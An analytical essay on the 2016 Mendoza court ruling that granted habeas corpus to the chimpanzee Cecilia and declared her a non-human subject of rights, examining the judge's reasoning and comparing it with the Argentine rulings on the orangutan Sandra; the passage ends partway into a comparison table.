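# The 2016 Cecilia chimpanzee ruling in Mendoza as a precedent for new legal persons

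## What the court in Mendoza decided, and what happened to Cecilia

On 3 November 2016, María Alejandra Mauricio, a criminal court judge in the Argentine province of Mendoza, granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee who lived alone in a concrete cage at the provincial zoo. The judge declared her a "sujeto de derecho no humano", a non-human legal subject, and ordered her transfer to a great ape sanctuary at Sorocaba, in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. AFADA, an Argentine association of officials and lawyers for animal rights, had filed the petition. It had already gone to court in Buenos Aires for an orangutan named Sandra. Cecilia reached Brazil in April 2017.

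The main record of the case is the judgment itself, the Tercer Juzgado de Garantías' (Third Court of Guarantees) *Presentación efectuada por A.F.A.D.A respecto del chimpancé “Cecilia”* (2016). One passage mistakenly calls her "the orangutan Cecilia", and the judgment is inconsistent about her age. AFADA's president put it at about 30 in the petition, while the judge wrote 20. The lower figure fits the other evidence better, since the sanctuary gives 1997 as her year of birth.

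### The legal terms

A legal person, or subject of rights (in Spanish "sujeto de derecho"), is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights. Human beings and companies are both legal persons. Lawyers distinguish legal capacity, the ability to hold rights, from capacity to act, the ability to exercise them oneself. A newborn can own a house, for example, but someone else would have to sell it on the child's behalf. Mauricio put the great apes in the same position, with legal capacity but no capacity to act.

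Habeas corpus is an urgent court action to end or correct an unlawful detention. Article 43 of the Argentine constitution provides for it when someone's physical liberty is under attack or the conditions of a detention become unlawfully worse. The detained person or anyone acting on their behalf can file, which is how an association could file for an ape. In *El diseño de un dispositivo de inclusión*, a study of the two ape cases, the anthropologist Carman and the legal scholar Berros (2024) recall that habeas corpus was one of the last resorts of people searching for relatives who disappeared under Argentina's last military dictatorship.

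Amparo, which rests on the same article, is a fast-track action against violations of constitutional rights other than physical liberty. Associations can use it to defend collective rights, such as the right to a healthy environment. An opponent of Cecilia's transfer later also tried to use it.

The civil code was an obstacle to AFADA's case. Article 227 defines movable things as those that can go from one place to another, either by moving themselves or because an external force moves them. Legal commentators put animals in the self-moving group, along with cars. A thing has an owner and holds no rights, so on this reading the zoo could not be said to detain Cecilia, just as a driver cannot be said to detain a car.

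### From the petition to the agreement

Cecilia had shared her cage with two other chimpanzees, Charly and Xuxa. Charly died in July 2014. Pedro Pozas Terrados visited the zoo that September. He ran the Spanish branch of the Great Ape Project, an international campaign for basic rights for apes. By his account in *Cecilia el estandarte de la igualdad*, he found the two survivors in a "cement cave" and told reporters that they should go to Sorocaba, a sanctuary affiliated with his organisation. The zoo's director spoke of a plan to enlarge the enclosure, but the province had no money for it. Xuxa died in January 2015, leaving Cecilia alone.

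AFADA filed for habeas corpus on Cecilia's behalf that year. Its president, Pablo Buompadre, described a very small cage with a concrete floor and walls, no straw or blankets, and no drinking trough of her own. Temperatures passed 40°C in summer and fell below freezing in winter, and visitors threw things at her. He called Cecilia a "non-human person" who had committed no crime and was serving a prison sentence no judge had imposed, but he did not ask the court to regard chimpanzees as human. He asked it to free her and send her to Sorocaba, or another sanctuary if specialists recommended one.

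Fernando Simón, the province's State Attorney, asked the judge to reject the petition. He accepted that animals deserve protection, but argued that habeas corpus requires a human person and that an animal is still a thing under article 227. He also denied that there was any detention, arguing that a detention is a temporary measure that a competent authority orders against a person, and that freedom of movement belongs only to human beings. He said the cage was lawful because a provincial law of 1897 had provided for the zoo and for keeping animals in it. He also objected that AFADA had not proved its existence or its capacity to sue.

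Mauricio and two court officers inspected the zoo on 7 July 2015, in the southern winter. The Tercer Juzgado de Garantías reports that on a surprise visit, apparently this one, she found Cecilia sitting in the only corner that the sun reached, with an empty drinking trough and a few balls, ropes and car tyres to play with. Trees and bushes were painted on the concrete walls. The judge did not blame the keepers; she thought a proper enclosure was beyond the community's means. In a 2019 interview with Carman and Berros, she said she went back many times with a bag of bananas.

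The court also obtained three expert reports. Two came from the veterinarians Jennifer Ibarra and José Emilio Gassull, and the published judgment leaves the third expert's name blank. Mauricio told Carman and Berros that the court had asked the experts a very long list of questions about chimpanzees' emotional lives, including whether they become depressed and whether they play together. She used the experts' answers as the factual basis for her argument that a chimpanzee can hold rights.

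After a hearing on 2 September 2015, Simón made the province's first offer, which was to send Cecilia to another zoo, Bubalcó. This was an awkward choice because the court's file already held a report by Pozas Terrados on Toti, a chimpanzee at Bubalcó whom he elsewhere described as isolated and depressed. Mauricio did not explain in her judgment why the plan fell through. But a new provincial government then took office, with a new environment secretary, Humberto Mingorance, and a new zoo director, Mariana Caram. Both wanted to turn the Mendoza zoo into an "ecopark" and find sanctuaries for its animals.

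At a further hearing, with the new officials and the State Attorney's lawyers present, the two sides agreed that Sorocaba was the best option. The officials then reported that the transfer was feasible and would take three to six months to arrange. The court, which had not yet issued its judgment, gave them six months.

By the time Mauricio decided the case, the province no longer opposed the transfer, and she wrote that she would rule in line with what the provincial government had proposed. She still wrote a full judgment and answered Simón's objections in it, so the GAP Project's *Historic court ruling in Argentina orders zoo chimpanzee is moved to Sanctuary* (2016), a news item from the campaign behind the sanctuary, goes too far in saying that the decision was taken at a "hearing of conciliation". But the agreement does limit what the case tested. Cecilia's destination no longer depended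 on whether she was a thing or a subject of rights. The province, which had argued that she was a thing, now wanted the same outcome as AFADA and had little reason to appeal.

### The six orders

The judgment ends with six numbered orders:

1. Mauricio granted the habeas corpus that Buompadre had filed.
2. She declared Cecilia a "sujeto de derecho no humano".
3. She ordered Cecilia's transfer to the Sorocaba sanctuary before the start of autumn, "as agreed by the parties".
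4. She commended Caram, Mingorance and two other officials for their cooperation.
5. She asked the provincial legislature to give the authorities the legal tools to end the confinement of other animals in unsuitable conditions, among them the zoo's elephants, lions, tigers and brown bears.
6. She recalled four sayings about kindness to animals, which she attributed to Kant, Anatole France, Buddha and Gandhi.

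Only the third order required anyone to act. The second gave Cecilia a status, but Mauricio did not list the rights that came with it. She wrote that she was not giving apes the rights in the civil code, and that other state bodies had to work out which rights apes do have. The only right she tied directly to the outcome was Cecilia's right to live in an environment and conditions proper to her species. The fifth order was a request that the legislature was free to ignore. No binding order in the judgment covers the elephants or the lions.

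English versions of the second order, which made the case famous, word it differently. A certified translation, the Tercer Juzgado de Garantías' *Presented by A.F.A.D.A about the Chimpanzee "Cecilia"* (2016), calls Cecilia "a non human legal person". The Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Acción de hábeas corpus presentada por la Asociación de Funcionarios y Abogados*, an English summary despite its title, calls her "a non-human person". *Argentina court case*, a database entry by Kauffman, Haas and colleagues (2025), describes her as "a subject of non-human rights", which applies "non-human" to the rights instead of to Cecilia. Spanish grammar allows that reading, but elsewhere in the judgment Mauricio wrote "sujetos no humanos de derecho", where "non-human" can only describe the subjects.

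The Spanish text of the order does not contain the word "persona". In strict legal usage this matters little, because a legal person means a holder of rights, and Mauricio herself remarked that the law equates the two. She also used the word once in her reasoning, though not in her orders, where she wrote that primates "son personas en tanto sujetos de derechos no humanos" (they are persons insofar as they are non-human subjects of rights). The certified translation uses "non-human legal person" in both places, so the difference is not visible in English.

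Citing the case in English therefore requires care. Saying that the court "declared a chimpanzee a person" repeats wording from its reasoning or from a translation. In ordinary English, "person" also suggests the full set of human rights, which Mauricio expressly did not grant. A Spanish-speaking lawyer could read "legal person" too narrowly, as meaning a company or association, because its literal equivalent, "persona jurídica", is the usual term for those.

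### The attempt to stop the transfer

The judgment met resistance. Proyecto GAP's *Un caso llamado Cecilia* (2017), an angry article by the sanctuary's director, Pedro Ynterian, reports that three of the zoo's four veterinarians opposed the move. Then a man named Hugo Edgardo Pometti brought an amparo against the province, asking a court to annul the transfer and keep Cecilia in Mendoza to preserve the province's natural and cultural heritage and its biodiversity. He argued that without her, the chimpanzee would be extinct in Mendoza. He added that people had raised her, that she knew nothing but the zoo, and that uprooting her would do irreversible harm. He also asked for an interim order to keep Cecilia and the other animals where they were for six months while the case was pending.

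A civil court refused the interim order on 25 January 2017 (*Pometti, Hugo c/Provincia de Mendoza p/ Accion de Amparo*, Trib. G.J.A. Nº 2, 2017). The judge reasoned that the request to keep Cecilia in place duplicated the main claim, so granting it would have given Pometti what he sought before any trial. An interim measure also cannot block another court's judgment. In a preliminary view of the merits, the judge thought that the law protects native biodiversity, whereas people had created this diversity artificially, and that preserving it could not prevail over the animals' right to live in conditions suited to their species. The judge cited the recent deaths of fifteen fallow deer at the former zoo as a sign that staying there could be dangerous.

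Pometti's witness was Gassull, one of the experts from the habeas corpus case. He testified that Sorocaba was a private zoo, not a sanctuary, with no trees and conditions "of terror". Questioning revealed that he had travelled there on a public holiday and had not got past the gate. He had based his opinion on conversations with other specialists and photographs from the internet. He also conceded that Mendoza was not the best place for Cecilia. The judge set his testimony aside as hearsay, which was fair given these facts, but as a result the court never examined conditions at the sanctuary.

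The court refused only the interim measures and ordered Pometti to pay costs. Accounts of the case often make it sound more final than that. A summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, for example, says the court denied the amparo itself. The main claim was to be assigned by lot to one of the province's 28 civil judges after the January recess, and its outcome is unclear. Pometti's lawyer had warned that the claim would lose its purpose once Cecilia left the country, and she left within three months.

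There is no sign that anyone appealed the habeas corpus ruling. The best evidence is that the province's lawyer, opposing Pometti's request, described the order as "firme", meaning final and no longer open to appeal. The province had lost the case and would have known if it had appealed. Without an appeal, no higher court reviewed the declaration of Cecilia's status.

### The move, and Cecilia's life since

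Cecilia went into quarantine in January 2017. According to Pozas Terrados, intruders headed for her cage three times, and two people were arrested the third time, but nobody established what they wanted. Ynterian adds that the Brazilian import permit expired and that Mauricio had to reaffirm her order and set a final deadline. Both men campaigned for the transfer, so their accounts of their opponents' motives call for some caution.

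Cecilia travelled by road to Ezeiza airport, near Buenos Aires, and then flew to São Paulo. According to Proyecto GAP, she reached the sanctuary at seven in the evening on 5 April, after a 48-hour journey. The judge's original deadline was the start of autumn, which falls in late March in Argentina, so the province missed it by about two weeks.

Her recovery was slow at first. In August 2017, the news report *Love beckons for recovering chimp in Brazil refuge* (Sulleiro, 2017) described her as still alone in her enclosure and under treatment for depression, while a male named Marcelino called to her from nearby. Most later information comes from the sanctuary's own organisation, the GAP Project, which has an interest in reporting a good outcome. Its undated profile, *Cecilia (Argentina)*, describes her as apathetic on arrival, without the facial expressions and calls typical of chimpanzees,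 but later expressive and active. About six months after the move, she began to share her space with others. By December 2018 she was living with Marcelino and in very good health, according to the GAP Project's *News from Cecilia, the first chimpanzee released by Habeas Corpus* (2018).

Unlike a released prisoner, Cecilia still lives under others' control. Carman and Berros point out that a sanctuary also manages the lives of its animals, and they describe her move as a passage from one system of control to another. She gained better conditions and the company of other chimpanzees at Sorocaba, which has more than forty. The staff have changed her companions over the years because she tends to dominate them. The latest news comes from the GAP Project's *Cecília and her new partner, Rakker* (July 2025). Cecilia, then 28, had been sharing an enclosure since June with Rakker, a shy 34-year-old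 male from the Amsterdam zoo who had lost his lifelong companion the year before.

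## How the judge argued that a chimpanzee can hold rights

Both sides wanted Cecilia to go to Sorocaba, so Mauricio could have approved the transfer in a few paragraphs, but she wrote 46 pages. Her first argument, an environmental one, was that Cecilia's wellbeing matters to the people of Mendoza and that an association may defend it in court for their sake. Her second was that Cecilia has rights of her own because she can feel. The two are hard to reconcile, because Mauricio treated Cecilia as part of the community's heritage in the first and denied that she is a thing anyone could own in the second.

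### Cecilia's wellbeing as a collective good

Mauricio first had to answer the State Attorney's objection that AFADA lacked standing, the right to bring the case. She started from the principle that the parties bring the facts and the judge decides which law applies to them. She took as her model *Kattan*, a 1983 federal case about a species of small dolphin. The claimants had asked for a ban on capturing the dolphins until scientists had studied the effects. The judge in that case thought a ruling about the future was impossible, but annulled two government permits to capture 14 of the animals, although nobody had explicitly asked for that.

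The rest of the legal framework came from the constitution and the general environment law, 25.675. Article 41 of the constitution gives all inhabitants the right to a healthy environment and requires the authorities to preserve the natural and cultural heritage. Article 43, the source of the amparo, lets affected people, the ombudsman and registered associations defend such rights. The environment law counts harm to "collective goods or values" as environmental damage. It lets anyone ask a court to stop such damage and gives the judge wide powers to protect the general interest.

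Argentine courts have understood "environment" broadly. Mauricio cited decisions that protected the landscape of Cariló and people's enjoyment of a public park. After a bus destroyed a group of street sculptures in Tandil, an appeal court awarded compensation for the "collective moral damage" to the town's inhabitants.

The judge reasoned that Cecilia was part of both the natural and the cultural heritage. Cecilia belonged to the natural heritage because the wild fauna law, 22.421, declares the protection of wild animals to be in the public interest, and its definition includes wild animals that live in captivity. In the judge's opinion, she also belonged to the cultural heritage because of her relationship with the people around her. The judge identified Cecilia's wellbeing as the collective good at stake, and considered looking after it part of the community's own quality of life.

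Mauricio argued that Cecilia could move to Brazil and remain part of Mendoza's heritage if people wanted her to, because a community's bond with its heritage does not depend on physical closeness. Sending her away seems at odds with preserving that heritage, but Mauricio also argued that Mendoza could not give her a good life.

Buompadre therefore had standing to sue as an affected person, whether or not he had proved that he represented an association. Capacete González (2016), a Spanish animal lawyer, adds in an admiring commentary, *Eficacia del habeas corpus para liberar a una chimpancé (Cecilia)*, that because a collective good was in danger, the judge had a duty to decide the substance of the case and could not dismiss it on procedural grounds.

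### Whether the environmental argument was enough

Mauricio probably could have ordered the transfer without recognizing Cecilia as a holder of rights. The environment law gave the judge the power to stop harm to a collective good, and in *Kattan* a court had protected animals without treating them as holders of rights. The zoo's ownership of Cecilia was not a major obstacle either, because Article 240 of the civil code, which Mauricio quoted, requires owners to use their property in ways compatible with collective rights.

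The natural heritage argument is the weaker of the two because chimpanzees come from Africa. In her fifth order, Mauricio herself asked the legislature to deal with "exotic" species foreign to Mendoza's geography and climate. The civil judge who heard Pometti's request two months later thought that the law protects native biodiversity. The cultural heritage argument is better, but Pometti also appealed to heritage, and he wanted Cecilia to stay. The cultural argument supports moving her only if the law protects her wellbeing rather than her presence in Mendoza. Mauricio cited no earlier case that had treated an individual animal's wellbeing as part of heritage.

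The environmental argument could justify the order to move Cecilia, but not the declaration that she was a subject of rights. Moreno Ortiz, who compares her case with others from New York and Colombia in *¿Son los chimpancés sujetos de derechos?*, points out that the interest in a healthy environment belongs to human beings and not to animals. On this argument, Cecilia gets a better life because the people of Mendoza have a claim to it. The argument also doesn't lead naturally to habeas corpus, which protects the individual in detention. Mauricio accepted this, and wrote that before she could rule on the writ she had to decide whether great apes are subjects of rights.

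### From the cruelty law to rights

Her second argument is scattered over several pages, but its core has three steps:

1. Law 14.346 makes cruelty to animals a crime, which presumes that animals feel.
2. A being that feels is not a thing, because things are by nature inanimate.
3. What is not a thing is a subject of rights.

Nobody in the case disputed the first step. The second is hard to reconcile with the civil code, which classes animals as things. Mauricio answered that the legal order is incoherent, since it also protects animals through the criminal law. In her view, the conflict between her ruling and the code was only apparent.

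*Los animales ante la ley. De objetos y sujetos* (Muñiz, 2016), published eight months before the ruling, shows how much of the code Judge Mauricio had to set aside. Besides Article 227, other articles deal with animals as the property of spouses, how people acquire them by hunting and fishing, and who owns a swarm of bees. Muñiz argues that if the legislature had wanted to make animals subjects of rights, it would have said so and specified who represents them. Congress had passed the code only in 2014, so Mauricio could hardly dismiss it as outdated.

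*Persona física no humana, su creación pretoriana en el sistema jurídico argentino*, a student conference paper by Costabel and Leiva (2017), sides with the judges but describes the ape rulings as contradicting the code and creating a new type of person. Capelluto's *Comentario al caso puma* agrees with Mauricio that "thing" is an unsuitable label for a sentient being. However, the law can still classify animals as things even if the label is unsuitable. It can also coherently restrict how owners treat their property. Mauricio's own environmental cases include an example, the historic buildings of La Plata.

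The third step has drawn the most serious objection, which Muñiz raised in a comment on a Buenos Aires case about 68 starving and diseased dogs. Their owner was not criminally responsible because of her mental health, and her lawyer wanted the dogs back. The court refused and called animals holders of rights. Muñiz agreed with the outcome but thought the conclusion about rights did not follow. The law protects rivers and plants without making them holders of rights, and corpses without making them persons. The court could simply have put the public interest in preventing cruelty above the owner's property right. Muñiz also quotes the legal philosopher Ricardo Guibourg, who had argued similarly about apes that it would be enough to forbid the mistreatment and decide where the animals should go.

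German and French law provide another counterexample. According to Muñiz, both codes distinguish animals from things, yet the French code keeps them under the rules on property, and he doubts that either makes them persons. A legal system can therefore deny that an animal is a thing without making it a person. Saskia Stucki, a legal scholar who welcomed the ruling in Verfassungsblog's *Toward Hominid and Other Humanoid Rights* (2016), also grants that not being a thing does not by itself prove that an animal is a person.

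Mauricio quoted Muñiz's summary of the theories behind animal rights, which range from Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer's view that the capacity to suffer is what matters to the idea that the Earth is a living organism with rights. She replied that he criticised these theories for the legal gaps they would leave, and that gaps are no reason to avoid opening the debate. Her reply misses his main point and does not mention the rivers and the corpses, which are in the same article.

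Mauricio came close to giving a better answer. In another passage of the judgment, Tercer Juzgado de Garantías, she wrote that law 14.346 protects the animal's own right not to be an object of human cruelty. If that is correct, the third step is unnecessary, because animals already have one right under a statute, and whoever holds a right is a subject of rights. The wording gives her some support, because the statute punishes people who make animals "victims" of cruelty, and a river is not a victim in that sense. Muñiz reads the same law as imposing a duty on human beings in the public interest. Both readings are possible, and Mauricio offered no legislative history or case law for hers. Her reading is still the strongest argument in the judgment, and it covers far more animals than the great apes.

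### What the evidence about chimpanzees adds

Mauricio listed the experts' findings that chimpanzees reason, recognise themselves, mourn, deceive one another, make tools, use symbols, plan ambushes when they hunt and have different cultures. She also included "moral status" among the findings, although no veterinarian can establish that by examining an animal. Whether a chimpanzee has moral status is closer to the question the court had to answer.

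Judge Mauricio wrote that great apes "son seres sintientes por ello son sujetos de derechos no humanos" (they are sentient beings and for that reason non-human subjects of rights). In the certified translation, Tercer Juzgado de Garantías, they "have non-human rights", which obscures the inference from sentience to legal status. But Mauricio also wrote that animals have fundamental rights because of their emotions and "metacognitive abilities", meaning the ability to monitor their own thinking. If sentience is enough for rights, metacognitive abilities should not matter. She never settled whether they are a second requirement or just extra evidence that chimpanzees resemble us.

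Mauricio found that chimpanzees reach the intellectual level of a four-year-old child, and concluded that they have legal capacity but lack the capacity to act. This well-known comparison supports the claim that chimpanzees lack the capacity to act. It does little to show that they have legal capacity, because children have rights from birth, regardless of their intelligence.

The argument from genetic similarity is weaker still. Mauricio used it to answer those who think only human genes can make a subject of rights, replying that great apes share most of ours. She put the figure at 94 to 99 per cent in one place and 94 to 96 per cent in another. A court can't determine from either figure which shared or unshared genes should matter for the law.

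### Newborns, conduct and the human point of view

Mauricio's best-known reply to critics is also based on birth. Critics ask how an animal could exercise a right. She answered that newborns and people with severe mental disabilities cannot exercise theirs either, yet nobody denies that they are persons, and representatives act for them. An NGO, a state body or anyone who invokes a collective interest could do the same for animals.

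The judge made this argument carelessly. Her examples of people who hold rights but cannot exercise them included deaf people who use sign language, who can exercise theirs. She also described these groups as "incapaces de derecho", which normally means unable to hold rights, the opposite of what she needed to show, although she had used the terms correctly a few pages earlier.

The argument holds despite the slips. Stucki, writing in Verfassungsblog, treats it as obviously right, and it does refute the claim that a holder of rights must be able to exercise them. It also answers much of the objection from reciprocity, that only those who can bear duties can have rights. A New York appeal court relied on that objection in 2014 when it refused habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Tommy. Moreno Ortiz makes the reply explicit by noting that some human beings have rights even though they cannot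 bear duties.

The argument removes an obstacle to chimpanzee rights, but it does not show that feeling is sufficient for rights. A defender of the civil code can say that newborns have rights because they are human, whatever their abilities. Costabel and Leiva note that the code requires nothing of a human person beyond membership of the species. Mauricio would call this speciesism, but her only direct argument against it was the one about shared genes.

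The jurist Edgardo Saux, whom Mauricio quoted at length, raised the related objection that law governs conduct, and conduct belongs to persons. He argued that animals follow instinct, need or habit and have neither freedom nor will. Mauricio's reply that some human beings also lack will is sound. She added that animals are born free and that people take their freedom away, but this does not fit Cecilia, who was born in captivity, as Mauricio acknowledged two pages later.

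Saux's factual premise is also open to doubt. Moreno Ortiz cites a 2013 experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a reward and both get nothing if the other refuses. Adult chimpanzees tended to offer equal shares, as human children did. This result is hard to reconcile with blind instinct, although chimpanzees still cannot follow a statute.

Saux's second complaint, which he took from the jurist Sebastián Picasso, was that turning animals into persons is a "narcissistic illusion" that puts humans at the centre of the world and makes animals unwilling actors in the theatre of human law. He argued that we would respect them more by leaving them in peace. Mauricio replied that apes are already in that theatre, because people capture them, sell them and charge admission to see them, and that the law can only change their role.

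The judge was less successful at escaping the human point of view. In the interview with Carman and Berros, she asked why it always had to be "man looking at himself". Yet she justified recognising apes partly by appealing to human dignity, and wrote that helping Cecilia would let the people of Mendoza feel "a little more human". Muñiz also holds that cruelty to animals offends human dignity, but he derives only human duties from it, so this appeal to dignity is not enough to establish animal rights.

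### The "flesh and bones" argument

In the most inventive passage, the judge uses an opponent's words to support the opposite conclusion. Guillermo Borda, who wrote a standard treatise on civil law, had written that the state does not create persons. He described a person as the man of flesh and bone who is born, suffers, dies, eats, drinks, plays, sleeps, thinks and loves. Borda held that the law can only recognise such beings and cannot invent others, and he gave animals as an example of what it could never make into persons.

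Mauricio accepted this description of a person but not that it fits only human beings. She wrote that great apes are also flesh and bone, that they are born, suffer, drink, play, sleep and love, and that they can think abstractly. She argued that if these features make a human being a person, great apes must be persons too.

If the law only recognises persons who already exist, a judge can recognise some that it had overlooked, whereas someone who thinks the law creates persons will want the legislature to create new ones. Judge Mauricio took the first view, writing that she was placing great apes in the category "where they really belong".

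However, Borda was describing human beings and was not necessarily listing sufficient conditions for personhood. Dogs also suffer, play and sleep. Mauricio did not explain why Borda's conclusion about animals was wrong, except to point out that apes match much of his description. She wrote elsewhere that human dignity is a construction that changes over time, which fits poorly with a category that exists before the law.

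Costabel and Leiva defend the same outcome from the opposite premise, that "person" is a purely legal concept. They argue that the law already treats companies as persons, so nothing prevents it from adding another kind. This is easier to defend than Borda's theory, but it again raises the question of whether a provincial criminal judge may add one.

### Which animals, and which rights

The ruling gives several answers to the question of which animals have rights. Mauricio held that the great apes are subjects of rights because they are sentient. Two pages later she concluded from the cruelty law that "animals" are subjects of rights. She then denied that she was raising all animals to the category of persons and spoke of "primates", a group that also includes monkeys. Near the end she called for an end to exhibiting animals, on the ground that they are non-human subjects of rights.

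Moreno Ortiz sympathises with Judge Mauricio's caution in a new area of law, but does not find it reasonable to stop at primates if sentience is the criterion. He thinks the narrower wording is justifiable only because the case was about a chimpanzee. Stucki likewise sees nothing in the legal arguments that limits them to chimpanzees. They are right about the logic, but the narrower wording is a safer statement of what the court decided, because Mauricio's question was about great apes and her evidence was about chimpanzees.

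Mauricio was equally inconsistent about the rights themselves. She left it to other state bodies to list them, but then named several herself. She said apes have a right to be born, live, grow and die in the environment proper to their species, and an "inalienable" right to be born free and stay free. But Cecilia was not born free, and would not be free in a Brazilian sanctuary. Mauricio instead based the outcome on the more modest right to suitable surroundings and conditions.

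The judge cited the Universal Declaration of Animal Rights as authority for the right to freedom. She wrote that UNESCO drew it up in 1977 and the United Nations approved it, and she concluded that international law expressly recognises the right of great apes to live free. She appears to have repeated a common mistake about the declaration's status. An international league of animal rights groups adopted the text in 1977 and proclaimed it at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris the following year. Neither UNESCO's member states nor the UN General Assembly seems to have adopted it. The error does not affect her arguments from the cruelty law or from newborns, but it leaves her claim about international law without support, so anyone citing the ruling would do better to leave that claim out.

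### Habeas corpus without an unlawful detention

Mauricio rejected Buompadre's claim that Cecilia's detention was arbitrary, yet she granted a remedy for unlawful detention. Like the State Attorney, she thought the zoo was lawful, and she added that the province had brought Cecilia there in line with the laws and attitudes of the time.

Article 43 could have reconciled the zoo's lawfulness with the unlawfulness of Cecilia's captivity, because it also covers detentions whose conditions become unlawfully worse. AFADA had argued that Cecilia's conditions did so when her companions died. Mauricio quoted the provision but never found that this had happened. She relied instead on the general idea that societies change, and compared growing awareness of animal rights with the recognition of equal marriage and women's rights. That idea can explain how a lawful zoo might come to violate rights that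 nobody recognised in 1897, but it does not identify the rule that made Cecilia's captivity unlawful in 2016.

Her final, practical justification was that neither provincial procedure nor national law provided a specific action for captive animals, so she used habeas corpus and adapted it to an animal's situation. On this approach, an animal's essential rights correspond to the basic needs and conditions of its existence. The writ no longer had to restore freedom of movement, so an order to move Cecilia to a better enclosure could satisfy it. Capacete González finds this part of the ruling sensible and brilliant because the judge had a duty to decide and no more suitable procedure existed.

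But the amparo was a suitable procedure for the environmental argument. Mauricio herself said that the claimant's choice of procedure did not bind her. She could have followed *Kattan*, treated the petition as an environmental amparo and ordered the same transfer. The lack of a procedure was a problem only if the claim belonged to Cecilia herself.

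## The Sandra decisions and the ruling's weight in later courts

No other court has to follow Mauricio's ruling, so its influence depends on whether judges find it convincing. There is little evidence of that influence so far. Among the best-known later cases, one court cited Cecilia's case to support a similar declaration. Others cited the earlier decisions on the orangutan Sandra, refused habeas corpus, or helped an ape without deciding its legal status.

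### Holding, dictum and precedent

The holding of a judgment is the part that its outcome rests on, and a dictum is a remark that the outcome did not need. As a rough test, a statement is a dictum if the court would have reached the same result without it. The difference matters most in countries such as England and the United States, where the holdings of higher courts are binding precedent, which lower courts must follow. Other decisions, including foreign ones, are at most persuasive precedent, which a court may follow if it finds the reasoning convincing.

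Argentine courts tend to follow higher courts, but case law does not bind them, according to *La subjetividad jurídica de los animales según la jurisprudencia argentina* (Martínez and Porcelli, 2020), a review of the country's animal cases up to 2018. A judge may even contradict his or her own earlier rulings. Some provinces are stricter. In Río Negro, a judge who ruled on the chimpanzee Toti in 2023 treated decisions of the provincial high court as binding, but only for five years.

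Mauricio's court is a court of first instance, with no courts beneath it that its rulings could bind. The other provinces and the federal courts have their own hierarchies. Her ruling settled the case between AFADA and the province of Mendoza, and in other cases it is persuasive authority at most.

The line between holding and dicta in the judgment is debatable. Mauricio wrote that she could not rule on the writ without first deciding whether great apes are subjects of rights, so on her own account her answer is part of the holding. Her wider statements about "animals" and about ending their exhibition are dicta, because she did not need them to decide a case about one chimpanzee. A stricter reader could also call her conclusion about great apes dictum, since the parties had already agreed on the transfer and the environmental argument could have justified it.

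### The 2014 remark about Sandra

In November 2014 AFADA filed for habeas corpus on behalf of Sandra, who had lived at the Buenos Aires zoo for twenty years, and asked for her transfer to Sorocaba. A judge refused, an appeals chamber upheld the refusal, and AFADA appealed to the Federal Chamber of Criminal Cassation, one of the country's highest criminal courts.

Its ruling of 18 December is only a few paragraphs long. Mountain (2014) published an English version, *Translation of Argentine Court Ruling*, for the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation that brings habeas corpus cases for animals. Judges Alejandro Slokar and Ángela Ledesma wrote in a single paragraph that "it is necessary to recognize the animal as a subject of rights". They appealed to a "dynamic" interpretation of the law and cited two books by Eugenio Zaffaroni, a criminal law scholar and former Supreme Court judge.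 The third judge, Pedro David, did not join that paragraph, only the next one, which noted that a city prosecutor was already gathering evidence. All three then sent the case to the city's criminal courts, which had jurisdiction over it.

The remark about rights was a dictum, because David reached the same result without it. It also contains almost no argument. Martínez and Porcelli, who are sympathetic to animal rights, call it vague in its science, law and philosophy.

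Reuters and the newspaper *La Nación* nonetheless reported that Sandra could now leave for a sanctuary, because the court had recognised her as a "non-human person" unlawfully deprived of her freedom. The court had not ordered or permitted her release, had not found her detention unlawful, and had not used the phrase "non-human person". Mountain had passed the reports on, but wrote a day later, after obtaining the text, that the decision's meaning was unclear. The mistake persists in the database entry on Sandra by Kauffman and colleagues, which dates the cassation ruling to 2015 and says the court agreed that she was illegally deprived of freedom.

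### How Sandra gained a legal status and lost it

AFADA and the constitutional lawyer Andrés Gil Domínguez brought a second case in March 2015, an amparo against the city and the zoo. It went to Elena Liberatori, a judge in the city's administrative courts. Argentina had no other orangutan and few people who knew the species, so she heard three foreign specialists over Skype. In Villarino's *Sandra*, members of Liberatori's staff recall that the city objected but proposed no alternative.

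On 21 October 2015 Liberatori recognised Sandra as a subject of rights, told a panel of experts to write a binding report on what the city should do, and required the city to guarantee suitable living conditions and activities to preserve Sandra's cognitive abilities. She used the term "non-human person" in her reasoning. According to animallaw.info's English summary, *Asociacion de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales*, she saw no legal obstacle to reaching the same conclusion as the cassation judges. She therefore made their dictum part of an order, although their ruling gave her little reasoning to build on.

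Liberatori gave fuller reasons of her own, adopting Zaffaroni's view that the cruelty law protects the animal's own right not to be an object of human cruelty. That is also the strongest argument in Mauricio's judgment a year later. But the two judges disagreed about where legal categories come from. Liberatori, who had an anthropologist on her team, held that law is a social construction and that society can change who benefits from it. Mauricio thought her own ruling put apes in the category where they already belonged.

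Liberatori also warned against giving Sandra the rights of human beings. She quoted one of the experts, the animal welfare specialist Héctor Ferrari, who had said that putting a dress on a dog is also a way of mistreating it.

Both sides appealed. AFADA wanted the court to order the move to Sorocaba or, failing that, new enclosures. The city argued that animals are things and that people merely have duties concerning them. On 14 June 2016 Díaz, Schafrik de Núñez and Juan Lima (2016), in *Asociación de Funcionarios y Abogados por los Derechos de los Animales*, allowed each appeal in part. They revoked point 1 of Liberatori's orders, which declared Sandra a subject of rights, along with point 2, and confirmed point 3.

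This is easy to miss because the decision revokes point 1 without restating it. The judges struck out point 2 because Liberatori had left the content of her order to the experts, so the city could not know what it had to do. They gave no separate reason for revoking point 1. They observed that scholars disagree about whether animals are subjects of rights, citing Saux and Picasso, the critics Mauricio would answer five months later. They added that nobody on either side disputes that the law protects Sandra from cruelty. The chamber removed the declaration without holding that she is a thing, and left the question open.

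Later accounts often leave out the revocation. *Orangutana Sandra*, animallaw.info's summary of the appeal itself, reports the refusal of the transfer and the duties of care but not the revocation. An account that cites Sandra as an orangutan whom a court declared a legal person is incomplete unless it adds that a higher court revoked the declaration.

The city still had to keep Sandra's enclosure suitable for her species, set up indicators of her welfare and emotional state, look into giving her supervised company, plan her days and diet, and measure her stress without invasive methods. The chamber also accepted that an orangutan's living conditions in a public zoo are a collective good, which any inhabitant of the city may defend. This reasoning is close to Mauricio's environmental argument, and it supported obligations to Sandra without any declaration of her legal status.

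| | Sandra, 2014 | Sandra, 2015–2016 | Cecilia, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action used** | Habeas corpus | Amparo | Habeas corpus |
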